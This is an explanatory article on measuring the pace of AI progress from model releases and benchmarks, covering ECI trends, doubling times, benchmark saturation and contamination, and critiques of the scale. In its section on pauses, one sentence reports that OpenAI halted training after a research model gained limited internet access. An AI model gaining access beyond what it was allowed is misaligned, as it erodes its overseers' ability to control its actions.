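# Estimating the speed of AI progress from language model releases, and using the estimates to plan products and research

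## What "the speed of AI progress" means

The speed of AI progress is the rate at which AI systems become more capable. Most attempts to measure it rely on language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, because companies release new ones every few weeks and researchers can run the same tests on each. Researchers can then plot the models' scores against their release dates, fit a line and extend it to predict future scores. Governments, investors and AI companies use such estimates, as do people planning work that will still be unfinished when the next model is released.

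In an invented example, a software company wants to sell a tool for checking contracts. The best available model handles 60% of the company's test contracts correctly, and the product team wants 90% before it sells the tool. The team could spend four months engineering around the model's weaknesses, with code that splits each contract into clauses, checks the answers and sends doubtful cases to a lawyer. Or it could wait for a model that reaches 90% unaided. If new models add five percentage points a month to the score, the wait is six months, so the engineering gives the company a two-month head start. At two points a month, the wait is fifteen months and the head start is eleven. The company's choice therefore depends on how fast models improve.

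Product managers told Fortune (2024) that they did not want their current choices to lock them out of later progress. According to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026), a wrong choice means spending millions of dollars on a model that could be out of date by the end of the quarter. Customers do switch quickly. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports data from the web-hosting company Vercel in which models have a half-life of six weeks and most AI traffic runs on models less than two months old. A team with a four-month plan should probably expect to change models before it ships.

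### Models, releases and benchmarks

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers train it on text, adjusting the weights until it predicts well how a text continues. Further training makes the model follow instructions, write programs and operate other software. A version is one fixed set of weights, and its release is the date the developer makes it available to users.

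The weights do not change after that date. For Claude models, Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* guarantees that the company never updates the weights behind a model ID and releases any improved version under a new one. A researcher can therefore attach a score to a date. The guarantee does not cover the software around the model (request routing, safety classifiers, sampling), and Anthropic warns that changes to it occasionally alter behaviour slightly. Some older Claude models also have short names that point to the newest dated snapshot, so a researcher who tests by short name could measure two different versions in two different months.

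Developers also retire old versions. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* record the retirement of Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, exactly a year after the date in its model ID. Requests to it now return an error, so companies that built on it had to switch models whether or not they wanted a newer one.

Researchers compare versions using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score too high for it to distinguish between them. The measured rate of progress is then near zero, however fast the models are improving. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that tests meant to stay hard for years now saturate in months. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions designed to be hard for AI, the best models gained 30 percentage points in a year. The highest achievable score may also be below 100%,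 because some questions are invalid. A review that Stanford HAI cites found invalid questions in nine widely used benchmarks, from 2% of the items in one mathematics test to 42% in another.

The frontier is the best capability score that any released model has reached up to a given date. It never falls, and it rises only with a record release, which is a model that scores higher than every earlier one. A small, cheap model may matter a great deal to customers without raising the frontier.

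The term "reasoning model" appears in nearly every recent estimate. It means a model that developers have trained, largely by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts), to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, and many of analysts' current trend lines start or change slope at about that point.

### Four quantities that people call speed

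People who say AI is moving fast often base this on release frequency, which is the number of models released in a period, whatever their quality. In *The Release Clock*, Segreto counted the flagship releases of seven laboratories and found 8 in 2023, 12 in 2024, 24 in 2025 and 23 in the first half of 2026, or roughly one every eight days in that half-year. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026 and Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, 39 days later. A team can use such counts to estimate how often it will have a new model to test, but not how much better each model will be.

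The rate of progress here usually means how much the frontier score rises per unit of time. The two main measures are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the time horizon. The ECI combines many benchmarks into a single score. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, its frontier has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human expert working time, that a model is predicted to complete with a stated probability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from the research group METR, introduced this measure and found that the frontier's horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

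Speed can also refer to growth in what goes into the models. The usual input is compute, the amount of calculation developers use for training. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, as companies run more chips in parallel, train for longer and buy better chips. The supply of hardware is growing more slowly. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You estimate that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than during a surge in 2023. Inputs are useful to forecasters because companies must order chips and build data centres well before they release the models trained with them. However, there is no fixed rule for converting a fivefold increase in compute into a gain in test scores.

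Finally, the speed of AI progress can mean how quickly AI affects work, including what people get done, what firms pay for and which jobs exist. Revenue is a rough proxy for this. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annualised rate of 8 times in 2026 up to the time of writing. But revenue also depends on prices and buyers' enthusiasm, and a firm can pay for a tool long before the tool changes its output.

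High scores do not guarantee these effects. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate every job. METR's tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are well defined, with success criteria that a computer can check, and they require little of the background knowledge that an experienced employee uses at work.

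The four quantities can change independently. A laboratory may release three minor updates in a quarter without advancing the frontier, or the frontier may advance sharply while most offices work as they did before. The contract team needs to know how fast scores are rising, ideally on its own contracts. That rate would tell a ministry little about when to expect job losses, so the ministry needs evidence about work itself.

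### Straight-line rates

The simplest rate is a difference divided by a time. If a score starts at x₀ and rises by r points a year, then after t years it stands at

x(t) = x₀ + r · t

In Epoch AI's table of record ECI scores, o1-mini scored 136.64 on 12 September 2024 and o3, a later OpenAI reasoning model, scored 147.06 on 16 April 2025. That is a gain of 10.42 points in 216 days, or about 17.6 points a year. Measured from o1, which scored 142.67 on 17 December 2024, the rate up to o3 is only 13.4 points a year. The rate depends heavily on which two models are compared. Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year describes the longer run of records, so it is better for planning than a rate based on any two models.

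The scores themselves are uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for o1-mini runs from 132.97 to 138.02. That range of about five points is more than a third of a year's progress at the current rate.

The ECI scale, like the Celsius scale, has an arbitrary zero. Differences between scores are meaningful, but ratios such as "20% more capable" or "twice the ECI" are not.

### Exponential growth and doubling times

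Other quantities grow by multiplication. A time horizon has a true zero, and it makes sense to ask how long it takes to double. If that doubling time, T, stays constant, the growth is exponential:

x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/T)

Here x₀ is the starting value, and t and T are in the same unit. Each time t grows by T, the exponent grows by one and the value doubles. With a doubling time of seven months, a one-hour horizon becomes two hours after seven months, four after fourteen and eight after twenty-one.

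To turn a doubling time in months into a yearly growth factor, set t to 12:

yearly factor = 2^(12/T)

If a quantity doubles every T months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) per year, which is about 3.3 for T = 7 and about 10 for T = 3.6. Conversely, T = 12 / log₂(yearly factor), so tenfold yearly growth means a doubling every 12 / 3.32 = 3.6 months. Halving the doubling time squares the yearly factor, and the gap widens with every further year. After two years, one hour grows to about 11 hours with a seven-month doubling time and about 100 hours with a 3.6-month doubling time.

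Analysts often give the same rate in a third form, orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year. The table shows all three forms. Its compute and chip figures come from Epoch AI, and its seven-month figure comes from METR. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox's explainer for policymakers, reports that time horizons double about every 3.5 months in the period of reasoning models, which is close to the table's rate of tenfold per year.

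| Doubling time | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Quantity growing at about this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 10× | 1.0 | Time horizon in the period of reasoning models |
| 5.2 months | 5× | 0.7 | Training compute of frontier language models since 2020 |
| 7 months | 3.3× | 0.52 | Time horizon, long-run trend from 2019 |
| 9 months | 2.5× | 0.40 | Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter since 2024 |
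| 1.7 years | 1.49× | 0.17 | AI chip performance per dollar since 2023 |

### Why the charts use a logarithmic axis

On an ordinary chart an exponential curve hugs the bottom for years and then shoots up at the right-hand edge. The shape makes the latest period look special even when the doubling time has never changed. Most charts of AI progress avoid this with a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios: the step from one hour to two is as tall as the step from eight hours to sixteen. Under exponential growth every doubling takes the same time, and on this axis every doubling climbs the same height, so the points fall on a straight line. Taking logarithms of the formula gives the same result:

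log₁₀ x(t) = log₁₀ x₀ + (log₁₀ 2 / T) · t

This is a line with slope 0.301/T. When T is in years, the slope is the number of orders of magnitude per year in the table. Poleg plots the training compute of AI models this way, so each unit on the vertical axis is a tenfold increase.

A steeper line means a shorter doubling time, and an upward bend means acceleration, a lasting increase in the rate of progress. In a single jump, the line shifts upward and then continues at its old slope. A jump brings every later level of ability forward by the same number of months, whereas a steeper slope brings distant levels forward by more than near ones. Reasoning models seem to have produced both a jump and a steeper slope. Epoch AI found a one-off rise in performance and a trend two to three times as fast as that of other models, though several other accelerating curves fitted individual measures about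 as well.

Fox advises policymakers to watch the slope of the curve more than the current point on it. This is sound advice for a plan that runs over many months, because an error in the starting level shifts every forecast date by the same amount, while an error in the slope shifts later dates by more.

### Who makes the estimates, and for whom

Epoch AI, the source of several figures above, is a non-profit research organisation that had 21 full-time staff at the time of its *2025 impact report* (2026). Its clients include companies whose models it measures. OpenAI commissioned one of its mathematics benchmarks, and Google DeepMind commissioned the research behind the ECI. Epoch AI has also advised the UK AI Security Institute, the EU AI Office and investors such as Sequoia Capital. Luke Muehlhauser of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving uses its reports to estimate when advanced AI will arrive.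 Epoch AI gathered testimonials like his in a report that also asks for donations, so they are better evidence of who uses its numbers than of the numbers' accuracy.

METR is also a non-profit, but its purpose is narrower. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that METR aims to assess the risk that people lose control of frontier AI systems, and it measures time horizons as part of that work. It therefore does not try to measure every release. A measurement usually takes at least one to two weeks, and when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it still had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3.

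AI laboratories measure their own models and can do so before outsiders know the models exist. Anthropic keeps its own version of the ECI, the AECI, which also covers its unreleased models. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind reports using the method behind the ECI to assess internal models and inform decisions about them. Outsiders who rely on release dates see the same progress later.

Independent forecasters such as Todd and Segreto mostly don't run their own tests. They count releases, collect revenue figures and extend other people's trend lines. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used the ECI to set the recent rate of software progress in a model of when advanced AI will arrive. Forecasts that take their rate from the ECI will share its errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

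## Why frequent releases do not by themselves mean fast progress

Release frequency counts every model, but the rate of progress depends only on record releases. That rate is the product of two numbers:

rate of progress = average step between records × records per year

Suppose a laboratory's research adds 12 points a year to its best benchmark score. It could release a model every six months, each 6 points better than the last, or one every month, each 1 point better. The monthly schedule would produce six times as many releases, but the score would rise by 12 points a year on either schedule.

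Something similar happened with frontier models between 2024 and 2026. Epoch AI publishes the scores and release dates behind its ECI trend line, and they fall into two clear periods, divided by OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025.

| | o1-mini to GPT-5 | GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 12 September 2024 to 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 to 9 June 2026 |
| Length | 329 days | 306 days |
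| Rise in the frontier | 136.64 to 150.00 | 150.00 to 162.48 |
| New records | 5 | 7 |
| Records per year | 5.55 | 8.36 |
| Average step | 2.67 points | 1.78 points |
| Rate of progress | 14.8 points a year | 14.9 points a year |

Records came about 50% more often in the second period, but each was on average a third smaller, so the rate of progress hardly changed. Someone who followed only the launches would have thought progress had sped up by half. The average gains can be compared because the ECI scale is linear. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

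### Releases that set no record

Most releases do not advance the frontier. Epoch AI's table lists 55 models released after GPT-5, up to and including Claude Fable 5, and only 7 of them set a record. Between 12 June and 13 August 2026, developers released 20 more models that Epoch AI scored, about one every three days. Releases were about 70% more frequent than in the previous ten months, but the measured rate of progress was zero because none of the 20 models beat Claude Fable 5.

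That zero doesn't mean that research had stopped. Claude Opus 5 scored 161.59 in July, less than a point below the record, with a 90% interval from 158.91 to 164.69. A slightly higher score within that interval would have set a record. At 14 points a year, the frontier should also gain only about 2.5 points in nine weeks. Much longer gaps have occurred. In the release table, GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, from March 2023 to February 2024, while 54 other models came out. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls this a record run.

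Many of these models compete on price. In November 2026 Google released Gemini 4 Neon. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, found it slightly better than Gemini 4 Carbon and about 17% cheaper per task. Artificial Analysis also found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the older GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

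The frontier moved again in September, with Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by 23 October, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place at 169. GPT-6.1 Sol had 168, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied Fable 5.1 at 166. On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174.

From Claude Fable 5 in June to the day before Fable 5.2, the frontier rose at about 16 points a year, but including Fable 5.2 one day later raised that rate to about 27. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to records up to Claude Fable 5, had predicted 168 for mid-November, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174, so the new score was at the top of the expected range. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, described the score as "just one data point". They also announced a new scoring method that had moved the scores of models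 stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average. Over five months, an error of one point changes the yearly rate by more than two points.

Revisions to a model's score can be larger than the steps between records. Epoch AI calculates all the scores together, so one model's score can shift when new results arrive for other models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* listed GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Fable 5.1 at 164. Their October scores were 3 and 2 points higher. The news site ProPakistani reported Claude Fable 5's record score as 161, against 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. Both scores later rose by more than a point, and the gap between them is now 0.77. It seems unwise to read much into any single step of that size.

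A model can also set a record on one measure without setting one on another. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra led the general index and its mathematics version but trailed Fable 5.1 on software engineering, by 164 to 167. In November GPT-6.2 Astra came second to Fable 5.2 on Artificial Analysis' index. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law. A team that builds programming tools should count records on programming tests.

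### Turning a list of releases into data points

Before fitting a trend, analysts have to decide which releases count and how much weight to give each period. Epoch AI prepared its data in four ways to test whether progress had accelerated. The table shows each one applied to the six weeks between two record-setting models, GPT-5 Pro on 7 October 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November.

| Preparation | Result for these six weeks | Bias it removes | Bias it leaves |
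|---|---|---|---|
| Record releases | Two points: 150.29 and 153.06 | Small and weak models cannot pull the line down | Periods with many records get more weight, and lucky scores are more likely to count |
| Named releases: the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Includes GPT-5.1 at 149.63, slightly below GPT-5 | Disappointing flagships count as well as successful ones | Companies' naming choices affect what counts, and other developers are missing |
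| Daily maximum: the best score available on each day | 150.29 on each of 42 days, then 153.06 | Every day has equal weight, however many models came out | More frequent releases look like faster progress |
| Daily interpolation: a straight line from each record to the next | A steady rise, reaching 151.68 on 28 October | A higher release frequency no longer looks like faster progress | Values between records belong to no released model, and there are none after the latest record |

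A switch to more frequent releases can make progress look faster when a trend is fitted to the daily maximum. Suppose the best models improve at a steady 14 points a year and a record comes out every six months, so each record adds 7 points. Between records, the daily maximum stays flat while the underlying line keeps rising, so the maximum averages 3.5 points too low. If developers switch to monthly records, the average shortfall drops to 0.6 points. The daily maximum gains almost 3 extra points during the switch, and a line fitted across it is too steep, even though the pace of research hasn't changed. Interpolation avoids this bias by joining the records directly.

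Estimating progress from record-setting releases has a different weakness. Every score contains some error, and the highest of many scores is more likely than the others to be an overestimate. If developers released twenty equally good models, one or two would probably set records by luck, and more releases create more chances for this to happen. The named-release method reduces the problem by selecting models by name before anyone looks at their scores.

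Epoch AI's main conclusions held under all four preparations, so more frequent releases alone do not explain its finding that the trend became steeper with reasoning models.

### What release dates hide

A developer may use a model before releasing it. Two days before Fable 5.2 came out, *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reported that a research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model had proved a quantum-computing conjecture from 2008.

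A constant delay between internal use and release shifts a trend line later without changing its slope, but a changing delay distorts the slope. If laboratories shortened the delay from six months to two over the course of a year, the public would see sixteen months of progress in twelve. A true rate of 14 points a year would look like almost 19. Outsiders rarely know the delay, so they cannot easily correct for this.

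Some models never reach the public. *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to paying customers but kept its twin, Mythos 5.2, which lacks some of the safeguards, for vetted groups. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that independent testers could not evaluate the earlier Mythos 5 because access to it was also restricted. Epoch AI's release table lists no Mythos models, but on Epoch's separate cybersecurity index Claude Mythos Preview scored 165 in April 2026, three points above GPT-5.5, which came out the same month. The best public models are the right measure for a company choosing a model to build on, but they probably understate what the laboratories can do, which is a problem for a government that wants to know.

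Even the release date can be ambiguous. Google released Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September and to everyone on 13 October. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced access for a limited set of organisations on the first day and for ordinary users over the following days. Epoch AI's table gives 25 January 2024 as the release date of a model labelled "GPT-4 Turbo (Nov 2023)". At the current rate, a two-week difference amounts to about half a point, which hardly matters to a trend over several years but can affect who held the record in a given week.

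Release counts depend on how developers divide up their products. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Coder in six sizes on one day in September 2024, which gives six rows in the table. GPT-5.6 came in three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna. An analyst who counts rows will get a much higher release frequency than one who counts product launches, and comparing two years means little unless both are counted the same way.

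Version numbers are a poor guide to how much a model has improved. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both scored 61 on its index. GPT-6 Astra used fewer tokens, the pieces of text by which developers charge, but each token cost two and a half times as much. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the same company's index, despite the smaller change in version number. Developers choose version numbers, and they can have commercial reasons for calling a model a new generation.

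One name can also stand for several levels of performance. When Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5, the system routed about 8% of the tasks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the score reflected both models. Vals AI, another testing company, published two sets of scores, one of which included the older model's answers. Users can also set how much effort a model puts into a task. In tests by Artificial Analysis (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65 at its "xhigh" setting and 66 at maximum effort, which cost $1.04 more per task. A series of scores that uses the maximum setting for new models and a cheaper one for old models will overstate progress.

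Epoch AI scores a model only once it has results on at least four benchmarks, so a new model may not appear in the data until some time after its release. The most recent part of a chart may therefore look flat only because the tests are unfinished.

### Pauses and required waits

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. An outsider would struggle to find this pause in the release data. At 14 points a year, eleven days of progress is about 0.4 points, much less than the uncertainty in a single score. Any delay would show up only when the affected models came out, perhaps months later. Other companies also kept releasing models, and the frontier is the best score from any company. Someone looking for a pause in the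 list would be more likely to suspect the twelve weeks before 1 September, when no model set a new record.

A legally required wait could have a larger effect, depending on what it delayed. If a law made developers hold each finished model for 90 days and they kept working during that time, every later release would come 90 days late. The frontier would stall while the first models waited, then rise at its old rate, about 3.5 points below where it would have been without the law. An analyst who measured the rate across the stall would find a slowdown even though research had not slowed.

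If each company had to wait at least 90 days between releases, a developer gaining 14 points a year could release at most about four models a year, each about 3.5 points better than the last. Releases would be less frequent and the improvements between them larger, but the rate of progress would stay the same. Several companies releasing at different times might still set a new record every month. If they didn't, the trend would be harder to estimate because analysts would have fewer data points.

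In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This could slow research itself, depending on how much the new model would have contributed. A modest slowdown would take time to show in public scores. If the rate fell from 14 points a year to 12, the frontier would be only 2 points lower after a year, while Epoch AI's 90% interval for a new record in November 2026 is almost 10 points wide. Evaluators with access to unreleased models could detect the change sooner because they would not have to wait for each release.

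## Combining many benchmarks into one score

The ECI scores in the previous sections come from dozens of benchmarks, because no single benchmark can measure several years of progress. Early models all score near zero on a hard test, and the test later saturates, so it distinguishes between models for only part of the period. Test questions also leak into training data, and answers to some of them are marked incorrectly. SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of AI programming from 2024 to 2026, had all of these problems.

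### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. It contains 500 real issues, such as bug reports, from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the description of an issue and the code from before the human fix, and has to write its own fix. Tests that the model cannot see then check whether the issue is resolved and the rest of the program still works. OpenAI chose the 500 issues from a pool of 1,699, after three experts reviewed each one to exclude vague descriptions and unfair tests.

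The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI asked whether the remaining failures came from the models or the test. It had at least six software engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. The most common flaw was a test that accepts only one way of writing the fix. In one problem, the tests import a function called get_annotation, a name the description never mentions, so a correct fix fails if it uses any other name. Other tests check for features that aren't in the description.

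The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved every problem except these would score 83.6%, less than three points above the record at the time, so the benchmark was close to saturation.

Some models passed flawed problems anyway, because the answers were in their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter called edit_only, which the task description does not explicitly request. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that the project had added a parameter of that name at about that time. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the benchmark. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem. A higher score could therefore reflect better programming or better recall of the answers, and OpenAI stopped reporting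 scores on the test.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. In July, less than five months later, its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of the new test's tasks were broken, and the company withdrew the recommendation. A separate audit in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24%. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

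Scores also depend on how the tester runs the test. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that in February 2026 Epoch AI made a major upgrade to the tools, computing environment and token limits it gives each model, and that scores then rose significantly. Epoch AI re-tested the main models and now starts its chart from the upgrade. If it had added new models to the old chart, the effect of the upgrade would have looked like AI progress. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the computing set-up alone can change a coding score by more than the few percentage points that often separate the top models.

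### Ability, difficulty and slope

Exam boards have a similar problem when they compare students who sat different papers. Their solution, item response theory, also works for AI models. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each benchmark a difficulty, b, and a slope, a. The expected score is

expected score = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how quickly scores change around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the effect of the slope with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, which both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale. The last row of the table uses the current rate of progress, 14 points a year.

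| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Rise in ECI that takes the score from 20% to 80% | about 35 points | about 13 points |
| Time the frontier needs for that rise | about 2.5 years | about 11 months |

The table shows why good tests stop being useful so quickly. A steep benchmark separates models of similar ability well, but the best models pass through its useful range in less than a year. Near the top of the scale, further progress barely changes the score. When a model scores s, one more point of ability adds about a · s · (1 − s) to its score. On ARC-AGI, that is about five percentage points at a score of 50% but only one at 95%.

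To place models on a common scale, analysts turn the formula round and calculate ability from the score:

θ − b = (1/a) · ln(s / (1 − s))

Suppose a model called Old scored 30% on a benchmark called Easy, and a model called New scored 60% on one called Hard. Old and New have no test in common, but a third model, Middle, scored 80% on Easy and 20% on Hard. Suppose also that both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1.

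1. On Easy, ln(0.8/0.2) is 1.39 for Middle and ln(0.3/0.7) is −0.85 for Old. The difference is 2.23, and dividing by the slope puts Middle 22.3 points above Old.
2. On Hard, ln(0.6/0.4) is 0.41 for New and ln(0.2/0.8) is −1.39 for Middle. The difference is 1.79, so New is 17.9 points above Middle.
3. New is therefore about 40 points above Old.

The same scores show that Hard is 27.7 points more difficult than Easy, because Middle's ability is 13.9 points above Easy's difficulty and 13.9 below Hard's. Nobody tested New on Easy or Old on Hard, but the formula predicts scores of 96% and 3%. Those scores are so close to the limits that neither benchmark alone could have measured the gap between Old and New well.

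In a chain like this, an error in one link carries into every comparison that depends on it. If Middle had scored 75% on Easy instead of 80%, its lead over Old would shrink by almost 3 points, or about two and a half months of progress at the current rate. An error in a slope can have a larger effect. If Hard's slope were really 0.2, New's lead over Middle would halve.

Three models are too few to estimate the slopes, so analysts need more models with scores on both tests. If two models' scores s, converted to ln(s / (1 − s)), differ by 1 on Easy and by 2 on Hard, then Hard's slope is twice as steep. With hundreds of scores, analysts use a computer to find the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit them all.

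### From the Rosetta Stone paper to the ECI

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 benchmarks into one score for each of 179 models. After dropping models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, they had 1,324 of the 6,802 results in a complete table, or about a fifth. Their program minimised the squared differences between predicted and actual results, with a small penalty for extreme values. It did not use release dates or training compute, so the upward trend they found over time was not built into the method.

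Benchmark scores determine only relative positions. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves every prediction unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving every slope. Analysts therefore have to choose a zero and a unit. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, has an ability of 2.65.

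The frontier rose by 0.55 of these units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The result did not depend much on which benchmarks were included. Across 100 random selections, the median rate was 0.54, and 95% of the rates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. Ho and colleagues also checked whether developers had inflated the trend by training for well-known tests. Recent models came out 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that developers report than on those they don't. This difference equals about eleven weeks of progress and could be due to chance.

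The choice of period made a bigger difference. The main estimate uses data from 2023 onwards. Including the sparse earlier data lowered the rate to 0.42 units a year (interval 0.37 to 0.46). A reader commenting on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* objected to leaving out the older models, arguing that a longer series would show whether the method keeps working once today's benchmarks saturate.

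The ECI uses the same equation with more recent data. Epoch AI now fits it by Bayesian methods, which produce a range of plausible values for each ability instead of a single best one. The published score is the average of that range, and the 90% interval leaves out the top and bottom 5%. To qualify, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores outside that band say little about ability. Epoch AI then fixes the zero and the unit with two well-known models:

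ECI = 130 + 20 · (θ − θ of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) / (θ of GPT-5 − θ of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

The two anchor models have no margin of error because their scores are fixed. Every other model's margin of error describes the uncertainty in its position relative to them. In the Rosetta Stone paper, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ability of 1.81, so 20 ECI points correspond to about 0.84 of the paper's units. The paper's rate of progress is therefore roughly 13 ECI points a year. This conversion is approximate because Epoch AI has since changed both the data and the fitting method.

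A single score hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall ability predicted and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a highly specialised model can have a low ECI and still be very capable in its own field. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index and calculates new model abilities for a single field.

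### Lewis's objection to measuring speed

In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) disputes Epoch AI's claim that the ECI scale is linear and argues that no current measure of AI capability is linear.

1. Claims about speed need an interval scale, such as Celsius, on which one unit always stands for the same amount. A league table is not an interval scale of footballing ability.
2. Test scores can put models in the right order without showing how far apart they are.
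3. The distances on the ECI scale come from an assumption about the shape of the curve that links ability to scores.
4. Even a perfect scale for answering benchmark questions would not be a scale for capability.
5. People design benchmarks around current models, so the measuring instrument changes along with the thing it measures.
6. Therefore, statements such as "progress is twice as fast as before" may describe the scale and not the AI.

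The second premise is hard to dispute. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but not necessarily 50% better. *What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) gives an example from AI. In SWE-Milestone, a programming benchmark, 25 of the 98 graded tasks had tests that relied on names or file paths that the description never gave and a model could not infer. Removing these tests changed the models' scores but not their ranking.

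The third premise concerns the logistic curve, which makes the step from 50% to 73% exactly as large as the step from 73% to 88%. A different curve would give different distances, and we can't tell from the data which curve is right. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for the logistic curve. Lewis considers this a minor problem by itself, because a different curve would change small gaps between models but not the broad picture.

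He thinks a more serious problem is the assumption that every benchmark has the same curve, only shifted or stretched. Suppose scores rise steadily on a series of new benchmarks. The models could be improving steadily, or their improvement could be slowing while each new benchmark is more sensitive to small differences than the last. The equation can separate these cases only because it assumes a common shape. If each benchmark can have its own shape, the scores establish only the order of the models.

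The fourth premise concerns how the scores will be used. For an autopilot, the last fraction of a percent of reliability may be all that matters, while a system that makes scientific breakthroughs would be transformative even if it usually failed. The same ten-point gain on a test could mean very different things for these two systems, and we can't tell from a statistical model of the test scores which meaning applies.

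Lewis uses the fifth premise to question the best-known finding from the ECI, that scores have risen faster since 2024. Reasoning models arrived that year, along with many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills those models were likely to be best at. He calculated that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, on average. The ECI may therefore have begun to favour the new models' strengths just as they appeared. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive. The slopes would look the same if the newer tests really were more sensitive and the ECI corrected for this properly.

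### How a change of scale bends a straight line

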